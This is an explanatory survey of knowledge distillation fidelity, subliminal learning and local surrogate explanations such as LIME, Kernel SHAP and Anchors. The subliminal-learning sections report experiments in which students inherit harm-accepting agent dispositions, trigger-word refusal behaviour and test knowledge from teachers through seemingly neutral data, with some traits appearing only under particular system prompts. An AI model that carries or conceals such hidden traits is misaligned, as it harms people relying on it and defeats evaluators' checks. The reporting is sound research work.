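Judging by accuracy figures alone, the fidelity of the 2015 speech student could have been anywhere between 21.9% and 99.7%. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity directly for newer image and text classifiers by comparing the students' answers with their teachers' case by case.

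Stanton and colleagues distinguished a student's fidelity from its generalization, meaning its performance on new data from the same source. Craven and Shavlik had reported fidelity and accuracy separately for TREPAN in 1995, but research on distillation had concentrated on accuracy. Stanton and colleagues' 50 references include Zeng and Martinez's 2000 paper, as an early case of distilling ensembles, and the 2006 paper on compression, but none of the rule-extraction work of the 1990s.

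### Two measures and a control

Their first measure is agreement on the top class, which is fidelity as Craven measured it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities. If the teacher gives class i probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, then

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The measures can disagree, as in this invented example.

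| Model | Cat | Dog | Fox | Same top class as teacher | KL from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| Student A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.36 |
| Student B | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.13 | No | 0.07 |

Student B gives a different answer, yet its probabilities are much closer to the teacher's.

Agreement also rises when both models are good at the task. Two separately trained networks that are right on 75% and 95% of cases must agree on at least 70%, even though neither has copied the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student on a different teacher of the same kind and compared it with the first teacher. In their tests with image data, the second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own student did. Much of a student's agreement with its teacher would thus have occurred even if the student had been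 trained on a different teacher of the same kind.

### Copying an identical network

Stanton and colleagues trained students only on the teacher's outputs, so training on true labels could not cause a student to disagree with its teacher. In self-distillation, the student also has the teacher's architecture, so some setting of its weights reproduces the teacher exactly.

Copying worked with a small network and handwritten digits. The teacher had learned from 200 images and was about 85% accurate. A student was trained on the teacher's answers to 60,000 digit images and several hundred thousand other images of handwritten characters. It agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test digits, including some the teacher got wrong.

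Enlarging the transfer set did not produce close agreement for a ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 artificial images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces images resembling its training data. Agreement on test images rose but stayed below 80%. The student was more accurate than its teacher when there were few artificial images, but this advantage shrank as the transfer set grew and agreement improved. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which is more accurate than any single student, the student's accuracy rose slightly with agreement.

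They found similar disagreement on larger and different data sets, including IMDB, a collection of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Data | Networks in teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
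| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

The calculation used for TREPAN's trees also applies to IMDB because it has only two classes. With a single teacher network, only the student was right on 7.3% of reviews, and only the teacher on 6.3%. These disagreements mostly cancel out, leaving the student one percentage point more accurate. The student repeated about 65% of the teacher's errors.

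Larger ensembles were easier to copy, although one would expect them to be harder to copy if the student were too small. Stanton and colleagues suggest this is because averaging more networks smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes.

### Looking for the cause

Lack of capacity doesn't seem to explain why students disagree with their teachers. In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as its teacher and still disagrees with it. When the teacher was an ensemble, making the student deeper than the ensemble's members raised agreement by at most two or three percentage points.

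Alternatively, the transfer set may have too few images, or the wrong ones, for the student to learn exactly how the teacher behaves. Stanton and colleagues used an ensemble of five networks as the teacher and tried several ways of altering the training images. The most faithful student, trained on blends of pairs of images at a temperature of 4, reached 86% agreement. Ordinary flips and shifts at the same temperature gave 84.5%. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers lowered both agreement and accuracy. Craven had likewise found that unrealistic queries could lower a tree's fidelity on real cases.

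They also split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained the teacher on one half. A student trained on the teacher's answers to the other half was more faithful to the teacher, but less accurate, than one that reused the teacher's own images. This supports Ba and Caruana's advice to use fresh inputs if the goal is fidelity. Using both halves gave the highest accuracy, but the student still agreed with the teacher only about 85% of the time.

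The remaining possible cause was the training itself, since students often failed to match their teachers even on the transfer set. In self-distillation, agreement on that set was 95% with 50,000 artificial images, and it dropped to 60% under the heaviest alterations. Yet those heavy alterations gave better agreement on test images than some milder ones. A more varied transfer set helps to identify the teacher's function but also makes that function harder to fit.

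To study this more closely, Stanton and colleagues used a smaller network, a ResNet-20. After 300 passes through the transfer set, the student agreed with its teacher on 79.0% of it. After 5,000 passes the figure was 83.3%. They then started the student at a mixture of the teacher's final weights θₜ and random weights θᵣ:

starting weights = λθₜ + (1 − λ)θᵣ

For λ up to 0.25, training still ended at a poor solution. At λ = 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's untrained weights made no difference. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% when the student started from random weights.

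The experiment shows that ordinary training can fail to find a perfect solution even when one exists, but this does not explain every failure. With simple flips and shifts, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the transfer set and still disagreed with them on many test images, so the choice of data must matter too.

### How a poor copy can be the better classifier

A perfect copy makes the same errors as its teacher, so a student can outperform its teacher only by disagreeing with it. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) deliberately produced such students in *Born-Again Neural Networks* by training a network, then training a second one of the same design on its outputs. The name refers to Breiman and Shang's born again trees of 1996, which the paper credits with pioneering the idea. On approximating networks with decision trees, the paper cites Breiman and Shang's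 report and two papers from 2007 and 2017, but not TREPAN.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100 for four sizes of DenseNet, an image classifier.

| Parameters | Teacher | Student | Student also trained on labels | Student with shuffled probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.68% | 17.84% |
| 16.1 million | 17.69% | 16.69% | 16.93% | 17.43% |
| 22.4 million | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.50% | 16.84% |
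| 50.4 million | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.41% | 16.34% |

Every student beat its teacher, and adding the true labels made the students worse. For the last column, Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the teacher's probabilities among all the classes except its top choice, removing the information about which classes are similar. These students kept about 38% of the average gain, so dark knowledge in Hinton and colleagues' sense explains much of the benefit here but not all of it.

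The effect is less dependable than the table suggests. On the easier CIFAR-10, three of eight students had slightly higher error rates than their teachers. Furlanello and colleagues lowered the error further by averaging several generations of students into ensembles, but *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that ensembles of independently trained networks did better on CIFAR-10.

Disagreement with the teacher cannot be useful in itself, since a student that answered at random would disagree most. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, looked for a pattern in the disagreement by comparing the two models' confidence on individual examples. In most of their settings, the student exaggerated how sure or unsure the teacher was. On images, the student was even less sure than the teacher where the teacher was unsure, while on text it was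 usually even more sure where the teacher was confident.

They attribute this to gradient descent, the usual training method, which makes a model learn strong patterns in the data before weak ones. They prove this for linear regression, where a model trained for time t has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern of strength λ. A student learns from what its teacher has learned, so the fraction of the original pattern it learns is the teacher's fraction multiplied by its own.

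If a strong pattern has λ = 1 and a weak one has λ = 0.1, a teacher trained for t = 3 learns 95% of the strong pattern and 26% of the weak one, while a student trained for the same time learns 90% and 7%. The strong pattern therefore outweighs the weak one by about 4 to 1 in the teacher and 13 to 1 in the student. The student will generalise better if the weak patterns are mostly noise, but it will lose most of anything real but rare among them. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that a mismatch with the teacher can be good as long as it is not arbitrary.

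The proof covers only the linear case, though the same tendency was observed in small neural networks. It also does not imply that copying the teacher less is generally better. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied self-distillation on data sets of different sizes and found that, when data were scarce, the students that gained most in agreement with the teacher also gained most in accuracy.

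### When low fidelity does no harm

Whether a student agrees with its teacher arguably doesn't matter to someone who wants only an accurate small model, and Zhou said much the same about extracted rules in 2004. There is good evidence for this view. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared 30 pairs of teachers and students that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Distillation brought every student's probabilities closer to its teacher's, reducing the gap by more than half on average. It also made every student repeat more of the teacher's mistakes than the same network trained without a teacher. This did little harm to accuracy, because distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

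The reply is weaker when the teacher is much better than the student, since copying the teacher more closely is the obvious way to catch up. It also holds only if accuracy is all the user wants. Stanton and colleagues found that when they distilled ensembles, the most faithful student was always the best calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities came closest to the actual frequencies, but it was not always the most accurate. Calibration would matter to a hospital that acts only on predictions above 90%, even if two students were equally accurate.

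In language models, the untested properties may include truthfulness and ethical judgment. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, warn that a student can differ substantially from its teacher in both while matching it on standard measures. They suggest that a transfer set may contain few examples of such behaviour, and that a small student mainly learns what is common in the set. The reply fails altogether when the student is meant to explain the teacher, because a student can be accurate without reaching its answers the way the teacher does.

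### Measuring agreement in language models

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers can compare a student with its teacher on final answers, reasoning or single tokens.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On two sets of simple arithmetic problems, small students gave the same final answer as a teacher with 14 billion parameters up to 89.1% and 94.5% of the time, respectively. But agreement correlated negatively with success on all six mathematics tasks, significantly so on two. The correlations seem to use each student's improvement from distillation rather than its final accuracy, which makes them less surprising because a student that already agreed with a good teacher had little left to gain.

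They also compared the written reasoning, using a score for overlapping word sequences, and again found no significant correlation with performance. This score measures whether two explanations use similar words, not whether the student's steps are valid or whether the student reached the same conclusion by a different argument.

A student can agree closely with its teacher on individual tokens even when its answer is wrong. In *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 8 billion parameters generated answers, and a teacher with 32 billion scored each token. Tokens in wrong answers on which the two closely agreed made up 67.8% of all tokens, a figure that is large mainly because most of the text belonged to wrong answers. Calculating from the paper's four categories shows that the models agreed on 92% of tokens in wrong answers and 94% in right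 ones, so token-level fidelity is almost useless for judging whether an answer is correct.

Agents carry out tasks in many steps, so a student agent can be compared with its teacher by the actions each takes. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined a coding agent trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work. The student used every type of action its teacher used, but less evenly than the teacher did. The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed runs shared 19.3%, a difference too small to show that imitation caused the successes.

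### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

All these measurements use tasks the student was meant to learn. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can also pick up a trait that appears nowhere in its transfer set, an effect they called subliminal learning. The experiment has four steps.

1. Give a language model a system prompt (standing instructions) to love cats. This is the teacher.
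2. Ask it to continue sequences of random-looking numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Take a fresh copy of the same model, without the prompt, and train it on these sequences. This is the student.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often says "cat". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

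The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA, a common shortcut, freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how freely the model can change. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favored cats. The student named the cat 87% of the time when they used rank 1 and 3% of the time when they trained all the weights.

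Nief and colleagues had concluded from similar results that the effect is an artifact of LoRA and is strongest at intermediate ranks. Feng and colleagues dispute this because, once they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect declined steadily as the rank rose. Other restrictions on the size of the change also strengthened the effect, and training all the weights could produce it too, given far more data. Feng and colleagues' account fits the evidence better because it also covers the cases without LoRA.

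Nief and colleagues' tests of context are more convincing. They trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, under different system prompts, then counted answers that mentioned wolves. Before training, 8.9% of answers did. These are the results at rank 32.

| System prompt in training | Asked with Qwen's usual prompt | Asked with no prompt | Asked with a ChatGPT prompt |
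|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A student network mentions wolves in 96% of its answers under one prompt and in fewer than 1% under another. Someone who tested it only under the second prompt would conclude that the teacher had passed nothing on to it.

### The shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues held that transfer through numbers requires teacher and student to start from the same model. Feng and colleagues report weak transfer between different models. Transfer can also fail when the model is shared. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex opinion such as "AI is superior to humans".

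*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) suggests as a possible explanation that distillation moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and that models with similar weights share behaviour that does not appear in the training text. Sharing initial weights did not help Stanton and colleagues' image networks, which seems to contradict this, but those weights were random and the teacher had since moved far from them. A prompted teacher has exactly the weights its student starts from. This resembles their other experiment, in which a student that started close enough to its teacher's final weights copied it almost perfectly.

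Training on ordinary text can pass a disposition from one model to a different one. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of the model Qwen3-32B, one more likely than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Both versions answered the same questions in science and other technical subjects, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They trained student models on these answers and tested them in scenarios where an agent must choose between its goal and human safety.

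| Student | Avoided harm after cautious teacher | Avoided harm after harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

The two teachers would have chosen different tokens at only about 2% of positions. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of training, the gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for the first student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for the second. Teachers built on a Mistral model had weaker and less consistent effects.

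Some hidden properties transfer much less easily. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained certain trigger words. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to ordinary requests almost never learned to do this, refusing 1.1% of triggered requests on average. Other students were trained on the same ordinary requests to match soft targets, the teachers' full probabilities, which cover what a teacher might have written as well as what it wrote. These students refused 57.5% of triggered requests, though they had seen no example of a trigger causing a refusal.

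In the same experiments, knowledge of test questions could pass from teacher to student through number sequences. On GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, a small Qwen student improved by 3.5 percentage points when its teacher had trained on the test and by 2.0 points when the teacher had not, a difference of three answers. The evidence is stronger on ARC-Challenge, an easier science test, where the student scored 56.3% with a teacher that had trained on the test and 47.4% with one that had not.

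### Distillation through a public interface

Developers can also distill a commercial model without access to its weights. They send it prompts through its public interface, record the replies and train a student on them. TREPAN learned from an oracle in the same way, with membership queries in place of prompts. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this to American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique in general but object to the scale, which they put at billions of tokens over millions of requests, and to the use of proxies to get around regional restrictions and terms of use. Craven could query his network for free and it always answered in the same way, whereas a company can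 charge for its model's answers, withhold them or alter them. The agencies recommend that American developers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers.

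## LIME, a simple model fitted around one prediction

TREPAN's trees and distilled students have to match their targets over the whole range of inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model to the target's behaviour only around a single input. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation of the target's answer. If a classifier diagnoses a patient with flu, for example, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

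LIME is "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with any target, because it uses only the target's outputs. In the rule-extraction terminology of the 1990s, it is a pedagogical method.

### How LIME works

LIME first breaks the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or the patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels) in a photograph. The target may use different features, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words, so LIME converts every sample back into the target's format before querying it. The procedure then has five steps.

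1. Pick a random number of components and remove that many at random, by deleting words or graying out patches.
2. Run the altered input through the target and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
3. Give the sample a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Repeat these steps several thousand times.
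5. Select K components and fit a linear model to them, so that samples with larger weights count for more.

Formally, if x is the input, f the target and g a candidate surrogate from a family G of readable models, LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The loss L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues use the weighted squared error

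L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where πₓ(z) is the weight from step 3, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which components are present, and z is the same sample in the target's format. Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K components and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K components exactly would take too much computation, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero.

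With 5,000 samples, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by an ensemble of 1,000 trees. Explaining a prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

### A three-word review

In an example with invented figures, a classifier gives the review "not bad film" a 90% probability of being positive. Each of the three words can be kept or removed, so the text has only eight versions. To keep the example small, LIME samples each once.

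For texts, D is usually the cosine distance. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, show that it depends only on how many words are missing. If s of d words are missing, then

D = 1 − √((d − s)/d)

Removing one word from a three-word text gives a cosine distance of D = 1 − √(2/3) = 0.184. The default kernel width in LIME's software corresponds to σ² = 0.125, so the shortened text gets a weight of exp(−0.184²/0.125) = 0.76.

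| Words kept | D | Weight | Target's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad film | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| not bad | 0.184 | 0.764 | 0.90 |
| not film | 0.184 | 0.764 | 0.40 |
| bad film | 0.184 | 0.764 | 0.10 |
| not | 0.423 | 0.240 | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.423 | 0.240 | 0.10 |
| film | 0.423 | 0.240 | 0.60 |
| (none) | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.60 |

The target's output does not depend on "film", and with K = 2 the lasso selects "not" and "bad". The eight versions fall into four groups according to which of these two words are present, and the surrogate has the form g = b + w₁ (if "not" is present) + w₂ (if "bad" is present).

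No surrogate of this form can match the target on all four groups. In such a surrogate, the value for both words, minus the values for each word alone, plus the value for neither, is always zero. The target's outputs give 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.60 = 1.00. Weighted least squares divides this difference of 1.00 among the groups in inverse proportion to their total weights. The inverse weights are 0.57, 1.00, 1.00 and 4.17, which add up to 6.73, so the errors are 0.08 for both words, 0.15 for each word alone and 0.62 for neither.

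| Words present | Total weight | Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.764 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Only "not" | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Only "bad" | 1.003 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.240 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

The weight of "not" is 0.82 − 0.25 = 0.57, and the weight of "bad" is 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27. With b = −0.02, the surrogate gives the whole review 0.82 instead of 0.90.

"Bad" has a positive weight even though, on its own, it lowers the probability from 60% to 10%. The weight is correct for this review, which becomes less positive without "bad". *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, a position paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), shows the same pattern for a real neural network and the sentence "This is not bad." Both "not" and "bad" count towards a positive verdict, because only their combination produces it.

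The fitted weights also depend on the kernel width.

| Kernel | Weight of "not" | Weight of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely narrow | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Default | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| So wide that all versions count equally | 0.30 | 0 |

In practice, changing the kernel width can even reverse a word's apparent effect on a prediction. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counted against the predicted class when the kernel was less than half its default width, and in favour of it at the default. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

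### LIME's parts and TREPAN's

Most of LIME's parts have a counterpart in the algorithm that Craven and Shavlik presented in 1995.

| Role | TREPAN | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | The network as oracle | The target f |
| Artificial inputs | Query instances from an instance model | The original input with components removed |
| Where the surrogate should match | Wherever the data are common | Near x, according to πₓ |
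| Surrogate | One decision tree with m-of-n tests | A new linear model for each prediction |
| Mismatch | Share of instances with a different class | Weighted squared error in the probability, L |
| Limit on complexity | Maximum number of internal nodes | Maximum number of components K, through Ω |

The correspondence between TREPAN and LIME is inexact in one respect, because TREPAN grows its tree one test at a time and does not minimise a single formula. LIME also gets more information from each query, because it normally uses the target model's probability and not just the predicted class.

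For text and images, LIME needs no training data, unlike TREPAN, because it makes all its samples from the input itself.

### Tests on targets with known features

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models that people could interpret directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books or DVDs as positive or negative, and restricted them so that each prediction depended on at most ten words. LIME then selected ten words for each test review. On average, it recovered over 90% of the words that the model used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

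A simpler "greedy" method removes whichever word contributes most to the prediction, then the next, until the prediction changes. It did much worse than LIME on the decision trees, where removing one word often doesn't change the prediction.

The test shows that LIME finds the right words for simple targets. It does not check whether LIME gives those words weights of the right size or sign, or whether the surrogate's predictions match the target's. It also could not include the complicated models that people need explained, because nobody knows which words those models use.

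Later theory filled part of this gap. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, for a linear target, LIME's weight for a word is approximately the target's coefficient for that word multiplied by a measure of how frequent the word is in the document and how rare it is elsewhere. For simple decision trees, the words that decide the prediction get large weights. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) has a similar result for tables of numbers, showing that the surrogate's weights are proportional to the target's coefficients when the target is linear.

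These proofs describe the weights LIME would produce with unlimited samples. Mardaoui and Garreau also bound how many samples it needs to get close to those weights, but at the default kernel width their bound contains a factor of e¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁶⁹, while LIME uses 5,000 samples by default. Their experiments agree with the theory, so LIME probably needs far fewer samples than the bound requires, but the bound doesn't guarantee accuracy at any practical sample size.

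Even a faithful list of words or features can mislead someone who reads it as a list of causes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give weight to suppressor variables, which are features unrelated to the outcome that a model uses to cancel out noise in other features. Such a weight correctly shows that the model uses the feature, but a reader would be wrong to infer that the feature itself is related to the outcome.

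### Tests with people

Unlike Craven, Ribeiro and colleagues put explanations in front of people and asked them to do something with the information.

In one experiment, the task was to choose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original posts, and the other on a version with many of the words that would be useless elsewhere removed. For instance, the word "Posting" in the message headers appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. To estimate how well the classifiers would do outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject.

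| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the usual test set would have chosen the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited participants online who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. The participants saw six posts with up to six highlighted words for each classifier. Each combination of explanation method and way of choosing posts had 100 participants, and all the combinations helped people identify the better classifier.

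LIME did better than the greedy method, and both did better with submodular pick, which selects posts whose explanations cover many important words without much repetition. It treats a word as important if it has large weights in many explanations, then adds posts one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most coverage. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The selected explanations give the user some view of the whole model, but they are separate surrogates and cannot classify a new post the way a TREPAN tree can.

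The greedy method also worked, so much of the benefit must have come from seeing which words mattered, and only part of it from how LIME found them.

Another group used the explanations to improve the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. After three rounds, averaging 3.6 minutes each, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages, which these participants had never seen.

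In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same predictions with LIME's explanations and answered again.

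| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample. But there was no control group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures again. The experiment also had no good classifier for comparison, so it cannot show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones or just make them more suspicious. The flaw also suited LIME, because snow fills whole patches of a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches could not explain a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", since the tone covers the whole picture.

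### What LIME took from the 1990s

Ribeiro and colleagues describe training a readable model on another model's predictions as a common approach, and cite Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN paper as one of three examples. Only one other paper among their 29 references dates from the 1990s, a proof about how closely an algorithm can approximate the best way to cover a set.

A more direct link is a paper Singh had worked on a year earlier, *Towards Extracting Faithful and Descriptive Representations of Latent Variable Models* (Sánchez, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2015), which is another of the three examples. It uses the term "pedagogical", describes Craven and Shavlik's use of a network as an oracle, and cites Thrun. The model being explained predicts facts, such as who works where, from patterns in text.

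Sánchez and colleagues built two global surrogates for this target, a set of 4,086 if-then rules and a Bayesian network, and compared their predictions with the target's on test data. The Bayesian network matched the target better. The rules were easier to read, and they showed that the target wrongly treated "move to" as evidence that one place contains another, an error the network did not expose.

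Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had thus recently seen fidelity conflict with readability in a global surrogate. They argue that a complicated model needs a complicated description, so a global surrogate small enough to read will be wrong in many places. Near one input, however, the model may behave simply enough for a short description to be accurate. In the position paper, they write that global explanations are often either unreadable or too simplistic, and again cite Craven and Shavlik.

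A good argument for fitting a surrogate around one prediction is that a global tree with 95% fidelity can disagree with the model on every input in a region that holds 5% of cases. A person in that region would get a wrong explanation despite the tree's high score. Craven had earlier found that fidelity and readability conflicted on NETtalk.

The LIME paper says its experiments demonstrate that keeping local fidelity with a global surrogate is a significant challenge, but they support this claim less than the paper suggests. The only global surrogate tested was parzen, which approximates the target with a smooth function and explains a prediction by that function's slope. It recovered far fewer of the important words than LIME. But parzen does not build a readable model, and its low score on reviews with thousands of possible words is little evidence of how a TREPAN tree would have done.

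Some later results from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, suggest that global descriptions can be short when the data are tables. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), two if-then rules covered, with high precision, 65% of the inputs to an ensemble of 400 trees that predicted people's incomes, and 81% of the inputs to one that predicted whether patients would return to hospital. The case for local surrogates is stronger for text and images, because no short tree could mention enough words or pixels.

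### Where to measure faithfulness

If the target is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating the explanation's faithfulness on the altered samples and showing the estimate to the user, and they suggest also using it to choose between kinds of surrogate. However, they report no such estimates in their experiments, only the recall of important words and the decisions of real or simulated users.

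In the film review example, the surrogate and the target fall on the same side of 50% for four of the eight versions. If each version counts according to its weight, agreement is 69%. A user who saw that figure would know to treat the surrogate's two weights with caution.

Craven measured fidelity on real test examples that TREPAN had not used. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed measuring it on the same samples the surrogate learned from, which should matter little with thousands of samples and only ten weights. Those samples are also artificial, which matters more, because texts with missing words and pictures with gray patches may be unlike anything the target was built to handle. A surrogate can match the target well on such samples and poorly on real inputs, or the reverse.

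The change has a practical reason. A user can check a global surrogate on the whole test set, but there may be no other real reviews close to a particular one. In tabular data, where many patients or borrowers resemble one another, a user could check a local surrogate on real neighbours.

### Kernel SHAP

In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, also at the University of Washington, kept LIME's regression but changed the weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call LIME's choices of loss, kernel and complexity limit heuristic, and derive their own from three requirements:

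- The surrogate's value for the original input must equal the target's.
- A component that is absent from the input gets no weight.
- If a change to the target increases a component's contribution, or leaves it the same, whatever else is present, its weight must not fall.

Only one set of weights, the Shapley values, meets all three. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. A component's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over every order in which one could add the components.

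In the film review, adding "bad" lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.10 when "not" is absent and raises it from 0.40 to 0.90 when "not" is present. These effects average to zero, so the value of "bad" is zero. The two effects of "not" are −0.20 and +0.80, so its value is 0.30. "Film" has no effect. Added to the 0.60 for the empty text, these values give 0.90, the target's prediction. LIME gave "bad" a weight of 0.27 and missed the target's prediction by 0.08.

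Going through every order is slow when there are many components. Kernel SHAP estimates the same values with a weighted linear regression, like LIME's but with Ω set to zero. A sample that keeps k of M components gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) k (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k components from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the surrogate to match the target on the empty input and the full one.

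Kernel SHAP's formula gives the same weight to k and M − k, so with 15 words, a sample that has lost one word counts as much as a sample that has lost fourteen. LIME would give the second sample very little weight because it is far from the original. Kernel SHAP is local in that it explains one prediction, but it does not concentrate on the target's behaviour near that input. It accounts for the whole difference between the target's output for that input and its output for an empty one.

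Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the results agree with human judgment. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a person with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and asked 30 people to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley values are 1 each. In this test and one about sharing prize money, people's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME's weights. This supports Shapley values as a fair way to assign credit when people already understand the model, but the tests did not examine whether Shapley values help people understand a model they cannot read.

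The paper has ten references. LIME is one of them, but none concerns rule extraction.

### Anchors

A list of weights gives no indication of how far from the input it applies. After seeing that "not" made one sentence more positive, a user might expect the same in another, where "not good" makes it negative. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the linear surrogate with an if-then rule whose conditions show where it applies. If A is the rule, x the input and z a random altered input, then

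precision of A = Pr[f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A's conditions]

coverage of A = Pr[z meets A's conditions]

A rule qualifies as an anchor if its precision is very probably at least 95%. If several rules qualify, the algorithm selects the one with the highest coverage. It builds rules one condition at a time, keeps the ten best candidates at each stage, and uses most of its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart.

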